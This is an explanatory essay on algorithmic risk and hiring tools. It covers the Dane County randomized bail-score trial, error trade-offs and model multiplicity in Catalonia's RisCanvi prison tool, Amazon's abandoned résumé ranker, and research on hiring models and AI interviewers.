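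Why judges rejected the old score's recommendations matters to anyone designing a new one. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) used the Virginia records to simulate alternative scores, including some designed to be fairer, and assumed that judges would comply with them as they had with the old score. If judges rejected the old recommendations because they thought age counted too heavily, they might follow a score without age more often. If they rejected them because there were no treatment programs, changing the formula would make little difference.

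This kind of leniency may also lead to more crime. In the 2019 study, people just above the cutoff were about 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years. The estimate is imprecise and seems too large for such a small difference in sentencing, but it suggests that incarceration prevented some crime. People can reasonably disagree about whether sparing more 20-year-olds from prison is worth some additional crimes. At sentencing, a judge can defend that choice by saying that a young offender is less to blame. Before trial, the court hasn't found the defendant guilty, so she would need a different reason, such as that jail harms a 20-year-old more than someone older.

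## A randomized trial of bail scores in Dane County, Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, tested its risk scores with an experiment, which Virginia did not do. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county showed judges a risk assessment in about half of its bail hearings, chosen effectively at random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first trial of its kind in real courtrooms.

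### Nine factors and a local framework

The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, a charge pending at the time of the arrest counts toward all three. The score for missed court dates also uses earlier convictions and missed dates. Age counts toward the score for new arrests, but it affects the violence flag only for people aged 20 or under whose current charge is violent. The PSA does not use race or sex.

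The scoring is the same in every county, but each county writes its own decision-making framework to turn the scores into recommendations, as Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. Dane County's framework had four levels, ranging from a signature bond, which lets a person go home without paying anything, to cash bail of more than $2,500.

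Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes how a county can write the current version of such a framework. A team that usually includes judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and police draws a grid with one score along each side, then picks a release level for every box. According to the guide, the team won't know at first how often local people with a given score will miss court or commit a crime. Even an exact figure wouldn't determine the release level. If 30% of people with a certain score miss a court date, one county might demand cash and another might send text messages. A county uses the framework to write down how much risk it will tolerate, which amounts to setting a threshold without stating how it weighed the consequences.

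Many counties also tell judges to consider stricter conditions for someone with no record who is charged with first-degree violence, even though that person will get very low scores. Dane County's recommendations centered on cash bail, but the guide's sample grids leave it out, partly because no well-designed study has found that it improves court attendance or safety.

Court commissioners preside at these hearings, and one of them, Jason Hanson, heard the vast majority of the cases. He liked the scores, but he doubted that the framework was based on evidence and suspected it came from a debate about community standards. He questioned its definition of violent crime, which covered offenses described with words like "shove" but, he said, not firing a gun into a building. He paid most attention to the risk of a missed court date. That fits Wisconsin law, which allows bail to be only as high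 as needed to bring the defendant back to court.

### The experiment

Everyone in the trial was in jail after an arrest. A typical hearing lasted three to seven minutes. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies, so a person given cash bail had to deposit the full amount or stay in jail. Some paid and went home, so cash bail did not always mean detention.

A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases only, the judge and the lawyers got a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the person's record. The table uses interim data on 1,891 people and covers only each person's first case in the first year. Imai and colleagues analyzed these data, and Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues did so later in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

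| | Tool not shown (943 cases) | Tool shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and judge both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Tool and judge both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases when he didn't see the printout and 25% when he did. In most of these disagreements, the tool's recommendation was harsher. It recommended cash bail in 36% of all cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25% whether or not he saw the printout. The printout had more effect on who got cash bail than on the overall rate. When the judge saw it, the share of people given cash bail rose from 43% to 52% among those for whom the tool recommended it and fell from 15% to 11% among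 the others.

### Whether the decisions improved

In this trial, a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have attended court and committed no crime on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. Because of selective labels, nobody can count the false positives directly.

Random assignment gets around this when the question is whether the tool changed the number of errors. Let TN be the share of all people in a group who got a signature bond and behaved, and FP the share who got cash bail but would have behaved without it. TN + FP is then the share who would behave if everyone got a signature bond. Apart from chance, this must be the same in both groups, so

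FP(shown) − FP(not shown) = TN(not shown) − TN(shown)

The court can't measure the false positives in either group, but it can measure the true negatives. Imai and colleagues counted 487 of the 943 people in the group without the tool (51.64%) who got a signature bond and made their court dates, compared with 484 of 948 (51.05%) in the group with the tool. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, this drop suggests that needless cash bail rose by about 0.6 percentage points with the tool. The share who got a signature bond and missed court also rose by 0.2 points, so total errors rose by 0.8 points.

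By the same arithmetic, errors fell by 1.7 points for new crimes and rose by 2.0 points for new violent crimes. All of these changes could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for people's records and other facts and found no significant change for any of the three outcomes. But each group had fewer than a thousand people, so a change of a few points could go undetected in the interim data.

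The method assumes that the printout affected people's behavior only through the bail decision, which may not be quite right. When a judge ordered supervision without saying how much, staff used the level on the printout if there was one and their own judgment if not. Hanson also thought he had become better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the tool's effect.

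The tool may have widened the gap between women and men in who got a signature bond. Without the tool, 79% of women and 74% of men got one, compared with 84% of women and 72% of men with it. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the tool made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for higher-risk men. But the data included only 400 women, and the difference may not be real. There was little sign that the tool affected racial differences. The share who got a signature bond was 73% without the tool and 74% with it for non-white people, and 77% and 75% for white people.

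### The tool or a language model deciding alone

The tool never decided a case by itself in the trial, but the data still give some idea of what would have happened if it had. In 195 cases, a judge who had not seen the tool's recommendation gave a signature bond when the tool would have recommended cash bail, and court records show how those people behaved. In 89 other cases, the judge set cash bail when the tool would have recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved on one. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for the tool, using the half of the trial in which judges saw its recommendations to narrow the range.

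The tool alone would have produced substantially more needless cash bail than the judge, especially for non-white people, without clearly reducing false negatives. For new violent crime, it would also have made significantly more errors in total.

Some of this probably reflects the county's framework more than the scores, because the framework was stricter than the judge. A tool that recommends cash bail for 36% of people will usually produce more false positives than a judge who imposes it on 25%, even if the tool ranks people by risk just as well. A fairer test of the scores' predictions would use a framework relaxed enough to recommend cash bail as often as the judge imposed it.

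Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts the PSA uses to Llama 3, a language model from 2024 that is far weaker than current ones, and asked it to decide each case. Llama 3 too was harsher than the judge, in every group by race and sex, and made more errors overall. Its instructions were to release people if the risk of needless incarceration was "too high" and to require cash bail if the risk of misconduct was "too high", with no definition of "too high". A newer model might predict better, but with the same instructions it would still have to supply its own threshold.

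### The cost of needless bail

Whether the judge or the tool did better depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues fix the cost of a false negative at 1 and let the cost of a false positive vary. The total cost of a way of deciding is then

cost = false negatives + (relative cost of needless bail × false positives)

For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better than the tool if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent crimes, the judge was clearly better if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as the crime. Below these ratios, the data don't show which was better. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better.

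Many people would accept the condition for missed court dates, since someone can lose a job over a few needless nights in jail. The condition for violent crime is harder to assess. A ratio of 0.35 means that the crime is almost three times as bad as the needless bail. The typical respondent in Stevenson and Mayson's survey rated a month in jail as bad as an aggravated assault, and by that rating the judge's decisions are better. But if the needless bail is $300 that the defendant pays the same afternoon, most people would think the assault far more than three times as bad, and the trial doesn't settle the question.

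Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best rule for combining the judge and the tool, with new crime as the outcome. They considered only rules that change in one direction as the scores rise. Under the best one, the judge sees the recommendation only when both scores are fairly high and the violence flag is on. This would reduce errors by about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation. Their best rule for when the judge should follow the tool is similar and would reduce errors even less. Imai and colleagues, using a different method, concluded that the tool's recommendations may be too severe unless missed court dates and new crimes are harmful enough. They add that jailing decisions may be too severe with or without the tool.

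### The full results

The final results, published in January 2024, cover all 30 months and follow people for two years. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the tool moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. For example, among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the tool and 58% when he didn't. But 28% of people in the first group and 27% in the second committed a new crime before their cases ended, a difference that could easily be chance. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change significantly either. Hanson had told the researchers in 2019 that he would be "astonished" by a result like this.

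Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The scores may not have separated people well, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Cash bail may also have done little to change behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, for example, a low cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way whatever the decision.

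If the estimate is right, it casts doubt on how the earlier analyses counted errors. They treat cash bail as correct for anyone who would miss court on a signature bond, even someone who would also miss court on cash bail. Imai and colleagues separate these "risky" people from "preventable" ones, who would misbehave only if the judge were lenient. A judge who wants to prevent crime needs to find the preventable people. If they are 5% of those arrested, finding all of them could cut new crime by nearly a fifth at most, which would be worthwhile. But the PSA predicts who will misbehave without estimating whose behavior bail would improve.

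The county expanded its use of the assessment before these results were available. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020. The judge may still depart from it. At a hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecution wanted $300 in cash from a man who was accused of attacking his fiancée and had missed a court date. The commissioner said the decision was close and gave him a signature bond, in line with the assessment.

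Dane County has unusual bail laws and the trial involved mostly one judge, so other counties could get different results. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more people after it adopted the PSA, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the PSA replaced an older risk tool, and the county changed other policies at the same time, so the PSA may not have caused these results.

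### Why simulations look better

The bail simulation that Stevenson and Doleac cite is much more optimistic. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City cases and simulated using its predictions to decide whom to jail. Its better predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or cut detention by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. To deal with selective labels, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that lenient judges release people whom stricter judges would jail.

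The two studies are broadly compatible. The New York model learned from many local cases, whereas the PSA applies the same points everywhere. The main New York simulation also kept the number of people in jail fixed and changed only who was jailed, so a strict framework couldn't hurt the model's results. The simulation let the model make the decisions, while Dane County's judge was free to ignore the tool. Some of the estimated gain could disappear if judges were pursuing other aims, as Virginia's judges may have been when they treated young people leniently.

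In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that about 90% of judges did worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of information that the algorithm lacked. Hanson could be one of these better judges, which would help explain why the tool alone did worse than he did. Because the trial involved mostly one judge, it can't show how the typical judge compares with the tool.

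Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide this research into three questions: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better with its help. The answers can differ, since a tool may predict better than judges but change nothing if they ignore it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons between tools and judges have produced mixed results, and that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools, and there is little evidence about when this makes decisions better or worse.

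### Advice that people ignore

In Dane County, a staff member attended the hearings and often brought up the assessment if nobody else had, which made it hard to ignore. Nobody has done this for Pennsylvania's sentencing score. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials in the state's criminal courts, reports that judges overwhelmingly ignore the score and call it "useless" and "boring".

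Lawyers can be just as hard to persuade. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, including Megan Stevenson, gave public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client was likely to get (*Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, 2026). The defenders had said they were very interested, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so rarely that the researchers couldn't measure whether it affected sentences.

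In interviews, some defenders distrusted the software because it lacked some of the information they had, even though its predictions were better. Others didn't want to change how they worked or doubted that it would help. Abrams and colleagues also found that ethical questions about the design could reduce trust. One possible question is whether the software should consider race. If judges in a county give Black defendants longer sentences, software that considers race may predict a Black client's sentence more accurately, but a lawyer who relies on it might advise the client to accept a worse plea deal.

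## RisCanvi in Catalonia: equally accurate models that disagree about a prisoner

Prisons in Catalonia, a region of Spain, have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It informs decisions made after conviction, such as whether a prisoner may go on leave, move to a more open regime or get parole. In 2026, two computer scientists built 78 alternative formulas that were about equally accurate, and found that the prediction for about three in ten people depended on the formula.

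### How RisCanvi works

The full assessment covers 43 factors. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) lists 20 static factors, such as the age when a person's criminal activity began, and 23 dynamic ones that can change over time, such as drug abuse and education. Prisoners can do little about some of the dynamic factors, such as a lack of money and the distance between the prison and home.

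Each prisoner gets a low, medium or high rating for each of five risks: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of the sentence, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Staff often start with a ten-factor screening version that has only two levels, and a high rating there leads to the full assessment. According to Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit the Catalan Justice Department commissioned, experts chose the weights for three of the risks in 2010. The formulas for the other two, general reoffending and breaking the terms of the sentence, use regression.

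In the audit's example, the screening formula for violence in prison adds 3 points each for a history of violence, bad conduct in prison, and drug or alcohol problems, and 2 points for a lack of money. It subtracts 3 if the person has already been sentenced. A score of 5 or more means high risk. A sentenced man with a violent past, a drug problem and no money scores 5 and is high risk, while the same man with money scores 3 and is low risk. Many people would object to a prison treating a man as more dangerous because he is poor, even if poverty helps predict violence.

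A board of prison staff uses the ratings when it recommends leave, open regime or parole, and a judge reviews the recommendation. Martínez Cristóbal, writing on algorithms in Spanish public administration, argues that judges tend to defer to the tool because they would take the blame if someone they released despite a high rating committed a crime. Staff can change a rating, but Singh and Castillo cite press reports that prosecutors used the original score to oppose parole in cases where staff had lowered a high rating and given reasons.

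Many prisoners don't have an up-to-date rating. They are supposed to be assessed every six months, but the newspaper Ara (2025) reported that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violence between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. Coverage has since improved. In 2024 it was 82.3% of classified prisoners, according to the 2026 budget of the Generalitat de Catalunya, the Catalan government.

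### What the auditors criticized

For general reoffending, the full version of RisCanvi gave a high rating to only 19% of the people who reoffended, a false negative rate of 81%. Its false positive rate was 6%. The screening version identified none of the people who went on to break the terms of their sentence.

Dribia traced these results to the cutoffs, which keep false positives low but produce many false negatives. The auditors thought no set of cutoffs could do well on every measure, and advised against choosing them on technical grounds alone. Antonio Andrés-Pueyo, one of RisCanvi's creators, similarly told Euronews (2024) that the people in charge can adjust the balance between the two kinds of error. That makes the cutoffs a political decision, but neither they nor the regression weights had changed since May 2017. Dribia found no record of the data behind the weights. The code had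 no technical documentation, so any change depended on one consultant at an outside company.

The Justice Department told Ara that the audit had found a "robust predictive capacity" comparable to foreign tools, and that it was working on recalibrating RisCanvi. The comparison is fair for how well RisCanvi ranks people. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing, the full version scored between 0.64 and 0.80, depending on which risk it was predicting, with 0.65 for general reoffending. But Carlos Castillo, one of the two computer scientists, told El País (2021) that people given the same 43 facts predict about as well as the formula. He thought the tool's main strength was its choice of facts.

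Dribia found no serious discrimination by sex, age or nationality in the full version, partly because of how it defined discrimination. It compared error rates between groups and treated a ratio below 0.8 or above 1.2 as a sign of bias. For general reoffending, the false positive rate for foreigners was 0.56 times the rate for Spaniards. But Dribia was looking for errors that fall more heavily on historically disadvantaged groups, and this gap favored foreigners. Martínez Cristóbal nevertheless cites the audit as evidence that RisCanvi treats foreigners worse. A Spanish prisoner wrongly rated high risk might reasonably ask why a gap of this size doesn't count when it hurts him. The answer depends on whether rules against discrimination exist to protect disadvantaged groups or to secure equal treatment for everyone.

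### Building the alternatives

Dribia recommended replacing RisCanvi's formulas with CatBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Singh and Castillo wanted to know whether simple point-based formulas could do as well.

Singh and Castillo first needed better records. For general reoffending, RisCanvi predicts whether a person will start serving a new prison sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. A return to prison is not enough, because Spanish courts can be slow and some people go back for crimes they committed before their first sentence. Officials had been checking this by hand. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program and refined it with researchers from the Justice Department until it reproduced every official label for releases from 2010 to 2015. The program gave them labels for 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, 17 times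 as many as in RisCanvi's training data.

They prefer this target to rearrest, because a court has examined the evidence and arrests are often uneven. It still misses unsolved crimes and those punished without prison. If judges are quicker to imprison foreigners than Spaniards for the same crime, the target will also exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

Singh and Castillo's formulas give each of the 43 factors a whole number of points and predict reoffending if the total reaches a cutoff. No factor can have negative points, so progress can never raise a prisoner's score, though some kinds of progress may not lower it. They then searched among formulas whose balanced error (the average of the false positive and false negative rates) was within one percentage point of the best they had found. Among these, they looked for the formulas whose false positive and false negative rates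 were closest to equal across groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

The researchers tested the formulas on people released in 2019, whom they had kept out of the training data. The largest gap was about 5 percentage points for the fairest formula the search found and 15 points for RisCanvi. The figures for women are less certain because women made up less than 4% of all releases.

### Why equally accurate models disagree

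The search produced 78 acceptable formulas. This is an example of model multiplicity, in which many models are about equally accurate but may disagree about a given person. Researchers also call it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give believable but conflicting accounts of the same crime. An official could have picked any of the 78 formulas, and a prisoner might get a low rating from one and a high rating from another.

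Similar accuracy guarantees surprisingly little agreement. Suppose each of the 78 formulas is wrong about 36% of people, which is close to the error rate of a single point-based formula in the 2019 group. If the mistakes are spread evenly, 28 formulas are wrong about each person and 50 are right. The number of pairs that disagree about that person is then

28 × 50 = 1,400 of 3,003 possible pairs, or 47%

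Two formulas picked at random would agree only 53% of the time. If they were all wrong about the same people, they would always agree.

Singh and Castillo found that two formulas from their pool agreed about a random person 91% of the time, even though they assigned very different points to the same factors. Most disagreements were about people with scores close to the cutoff. Earlier studies, including some that used COMPAS data, often found much more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that the requirements they set for the formulas, such as small gaps between groups, limited the disagreement.

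The 91% figure understates the problem for an individual. All 78 formulas agreed about nearly 70% of people, so for the other 30% at least one formula disagreed with the rest. These formulas are also only a sample of the acceptable ones, and a longer search might find others that reverse the prediction for more people.

### Giving the prisoner the lowest score

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any formula in the pool assigns. A prisoner would then count as high risk only if all 78 formulas rated them high risk.

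They base this on *favor rei*, the legal principle that doubt should favor the accused. Spanish prison law requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behavior as release approaches, so they argue that the law itself allows for doubt. They add that prisoners can't see the formula and have little chance of challenging it. A prisoner who could show that an equally good formula rated him low risk would have a strong case, and the rule gives him the benefit of that argument automatically.

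The principle normally concerns whether someone committed a crime, and these prisoners have already been convicted. Whether it should extend to forecasts about them is a moral question that the law's use of the word "probability" doesn't settle. There is also room for doubt when the formulas agree. In the 2019 group, about half of the people whom all 78 formulas flagged did not return to prison within the five years. Someone who thinks any serious doubt should favor the prisoner would have to release many of those flagged prisoners too.

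The main objection is about public safety, because the rule misses about 41 more reoffenders per 1,000 releases than a single point-based formula does. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the trade-off, but describe their approach as resolving arbitrariness to the institution's disadvantage instead of the individual's. Much of the harm, however, would fall on the victims of those 41 people. The rule would also wrongly rate about 108 fewer people as high-risk, so it is better than the single formula unless missing a reoffender is more than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging a prisoner.

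The rule's results also depend on how many formulas the researchers find. Adding a formula to the pool can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, so a larger pool means fewer high-risk ratings and more missed reoffenders. The size of the pool therefore works like a threshold, and officials would need to justify it in the same way.

Using 78 formulas may also be unnecessary. The training data included people released from 2015 to 2018 only if they reoffended, because nobody could yet confirm that the others had stayed out of prison for five years. Singh and Castillo give this as one reason the rule works well. If so, the rule partly corrects for formulas that flag too many people, and one formula with a higher cutoff might do the same. They found that the rule had higher balanced accuracy than combining the formulas or choosing one at random, but comparing it with one formula with a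 higher cutoff would be more informative.

Another complaint is that the rule may apply different formulas to two prisoners. This seems less serious, since every prisoner gets the benefit of the same 78 formulas.

### Comparing the mistakes

The 2019 group contained 1,881 people, of whom 29% reoffended. At that rate, 290 of every 1,000 people released reoffend and 710 do not. RisCanvi had a false positive rate of 5.2% and a false negative rate of 84.3%, so for every 1,000 people it produces about 37 false positives (0.052 × 710) and 244 false negatives (0.843 × 290). The table gives approximate counts for each approach, including rating nobody high risk.

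| | Wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rated high risk | 0 | 290 | 290 |
| RisCanvi | 37 | 244 | 281 |
| Lowest-risk rule | 197 | 90 | 287 |
| Single point-based formula | 305 | 49 | 354 |

RisCanvi and the lowest-risk rule are almost equally accurate, at 71.5% and 71.2% in Singh and Castillo's figures, and neither is much more accurate than rating nobody high risk. But they make very different mistakes. Replacing RisCanvi with the lowest-risk rule would catch 154 more reoffenders and wrongly flag 160 more people. The change is an improvement only if missing a reoffender is at least slightly worse than wrongly flagging a prisoner.

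Singh and Castillo prefer the new rule partly because its balanced accuracy (100% minus the balanced error) is 70.6%, while RisCanvi's is 55.3%. But when 290 people reoffend and 710 do not, missing one reoffender lowers balanced accuracy as much as wrongly flagging about 2.4 people. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad has no reason to accept that weighting.

The principle that doubt favors the accused doesn't clearly support the change either. The new rule is more lenient than the other new formulas, but it would rate about 397 people in 1,000 as high risk, while RisCanvi rates about 82. Someone who thinks wrongly flagging a prisoner is much worse than missing a reoffender should prefer RisCanvi to the new rule, and should prefer rating nobody high risk to both. Of the four approaches in the table, RisCanvi is the best only if the two mistakes are about equally bad. The exact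 limits are uncertain because they come from a single year of releases.

The comparison also reduces RisCanvi's three levels to two. Singh and Castillo don't say how they counted medium ratings, but their error rates for RisCanvi are close to Dribia's when it grouped medium with low. When Dribia grouped medium with high instead, the false positive rate for general reoffending rose from 6% to 17% and the false negative rate fell from 81% to 63%. At those rates, for every 1,000 people, RisCanvi would wrongly flag about 123 and miss about 183 who reoffend. The new rule would then be better even if a missed reoffender were only about 0.8 times as bad as a wrongly flagged prisoner. This is a rough estimate, because Dribia studied people released in 2015 and also counted new community sentences as reoffending.

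As in Pennsylvania, the harm a wrong flag does depends on what follows from it. In Catalonia, a wrongly flagged prisoner could lose a year of parole or be given a place in a drug program. Singh and Castillo think staff should choose such programs with models that estimate which help would reduce a person's risk. RisCanvi does not estimate this.

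## Amazon's abandoned résumé tool and the question of what a good hire is

Courts and prisons use risk scores to predict crime, which they define in different ways. Employers want to predict who will be a good hire, and there is even less agreement about what that means. The best-known failed hiring tool is an experimental one that Amazon built to rank résumés. Nearly everything the public knows about it comes from one Reuters article, Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which relied on five anonymous people familiar with the project.

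### What Reuters reported

Amazon's team started in 2014 and grew to about a dozen people in Edinburgh. They built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars. The training data were résumés that people, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years.

By 2015, Amazon had realized that the tool's ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills but favored verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat the specific terms as neutral, but the models might still have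 sorted people unfairly in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Executives lost hope, and the company disbanded the team by early 2017.

Later accounts often claim more. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool that discriminated* treats the tool as one Amazon had used, and attributes its end to discrimination alone. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied only on them, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Nobody has shown that the tool kept a particular woman from getting a job, although it may have.

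The cause of the bias is also less certain than many accounts suggest. Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, attributes the bias to the tool reproducing Amazon's existing workforce. But Dastin reported that the training data came from past applicants, not employees, and did not say what outcome the models predicted.

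Suppose a company has 1,000 old résumés, 800 from men and 200 from women, and hired 10% of each group. The word "women's" appears on 50 of the résumés, and the company hired 5 of those women. Nothing in these records would lead a model that predicts hiring to penalize the word, because the women who used it were hired at the same rate as everyone else. If recruiters had hired only 2 of the 50, the model could learn to penalize it. A model that measures how closely a new résumé resembles the old ones could penalize the word even if the recruiters had been perfectly fair, because 95% of the old résumés don't contain it. Changing the method would fix that problem, but if the penalty came from the recruiters' decisions, fixing it would require better evidence about who would have done the job well.

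### Choosing a target

A model trained on past interviews or hires predicts what recruiters like. If they used to reject graduates of a certain college, the model probably will too, even if those graduates would have done the job well. Supervisors' ratings come from people who have seen the work, but they also reflect whom the supervisors get along with. Sales figures seem more objective, but they depend partly on who got the busy shifts.

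Time in the job is easy to record, and it matters to employers who have to train replacements. In Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, the economist Mitch Hoffman describes using it as one proxy for quality, so that workers who left quickly counted as worse hires. This measure ranks someone who soon leaves for a better job below someone who stays because nobody else will hire her. Human Resources Online's *When algorithms outdo recruiters in hiring success rates* describes a study of 15 companies and more than 300,000 hires, in which managers chose worse candidates than an algorithm recommended, judged by how long the hires stayed. As with Virginia's judges, some of the managers may have had other aims, such as finding people who would work faster.

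Suppose a store has four applicants and time to interview two. One model predicts the chance that each will stay for a year, and another predicts their monthly sales. The last column of the table combines the two predictions, assuming that anyone who leaves does so after three months.

| Applicant | Chance of staying a year | Monthly sales | Expected first-year sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | $8,000 | $88,800 |
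| Ben | 75% | $9,000 | $87,750 |
| Carla | 60% | $12,000 | $100,800 |
| Dev | 40% | $14,000 | $92,400 |

Carla's expected time in the job, for example, is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 3 = 8.4 months, which at $12,000 a month comes to $100,800 in sales. The store interviews Ana and Ben if the target is staying, but Dev and Carla if it is monthly sales, which reverses the ranking. The combined target also favors Carla and Dev. But if each early departure costs the store as much as losing $20,000 in sales, Ana's total falls by $2,000 and Dev's by $12,000, so the store interviews Ana instead of Dev.

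The store can find out what a departure costs, but it is harder to say whether it should count against Dev if people tend to leave because the store changes their shifts at short notice. If Ana's predicted sales are low because the store used to give similar employees the quiet morning shifts, ranking by sales penalizes her for that scheduling.

The same target can also favor different people at different employers. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) studied a hiring platform in Mexico that gives applicants 42 questions about traits such as diligence and emotional control. Three large companies, including a coffeehouse chain and a clothing retailer, used the answers to predict who would stay more than 90 days. At least 85% of the time, each company's model ranked a worker there who stayed above one who left. Each model did no better than chance on the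 other companies' workers. Among people with middling scores for emotional control, a higher score raised predicted retention at two companies and lowered it at the third.

These results suggest that the models measured how well a person fits a workplace more than any general quality of the worker. For many applicants, a rejection might mean only that they had applied to the wrong company. Alidaee and colleagues estimated that sending each application to its best-matched company would raise the predicted chance of staying by 26.9 percentage points for the fifth of applications with the highest trait scores, and by 16.4 points for the lowest fifth. Part of the gain arises because some of the companies keep more of their workers whoever they hire. The researchers couldn't check these estimates because they had no retention records for the 172,242 applications.

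When a language model screens résumés, the written job requirements become the target. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found that numerical scores generally tracked differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments. The scores are useful only if whoever wrote the requirements knew what the job needed. *Decision Traces* (2026) reports that data on insurance agents complicate the usual finding that experience predicts performance, at least when software measures experience by keywords on a résumé.

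### Interviewing unfamiliar applicants

A model trained on past hires also gives unreliable estimates for the kinds of people a company has rarely interviewed. If the company follows those estimates, it never collects the data that would improve them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a solution to this problem using 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a large US company. Recruiters there rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about a tenth of interviews led to a hire.

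Li and colleagues compared the recruiters with two models. The ordinary model picks the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty to that estimate. Suppose one applicant's estimated chance is 12%, give or take 2 points, and another's is 9%, give or take 6. The ordinary model picks the first. The exploring model compares the top of each range, 14% and 15%, and picks the second. The result of the interview is then added to the data, which improves the estimates for similar people.

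| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models found far more people the company would hire than the recruiters did, but the ordinary one more than halved the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploring model raised the shares of Black, Hispanic and female applicants even when the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from its inputs. Its hiring rate was 5 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. A company that wants only the most hires per interview this year would choose the ordinary model, but one that values better information for later years, or wider access to interviews, might accept the lower rate.

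These simulations use old records, so the researchers had to work around selective labels. They used three methods, one of which relied on differences between strict and lenient screeners, as the New York bail study did with judges. The models did better under all three. The target is a weaker point, because success means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it, so the standard includes any prejudice among the interviewers. Li and colleagues had ratings and promotions for only a small number of hires. They call this evidence noisy, but it suggests that the applicants the models chose were no worse at the job.

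### When software conducts the interview

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested software that interviews job applicants. A recruiting company received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines and randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the main comparison covers the 53,660 people whom the company assigned directly to one kind of interviewer.

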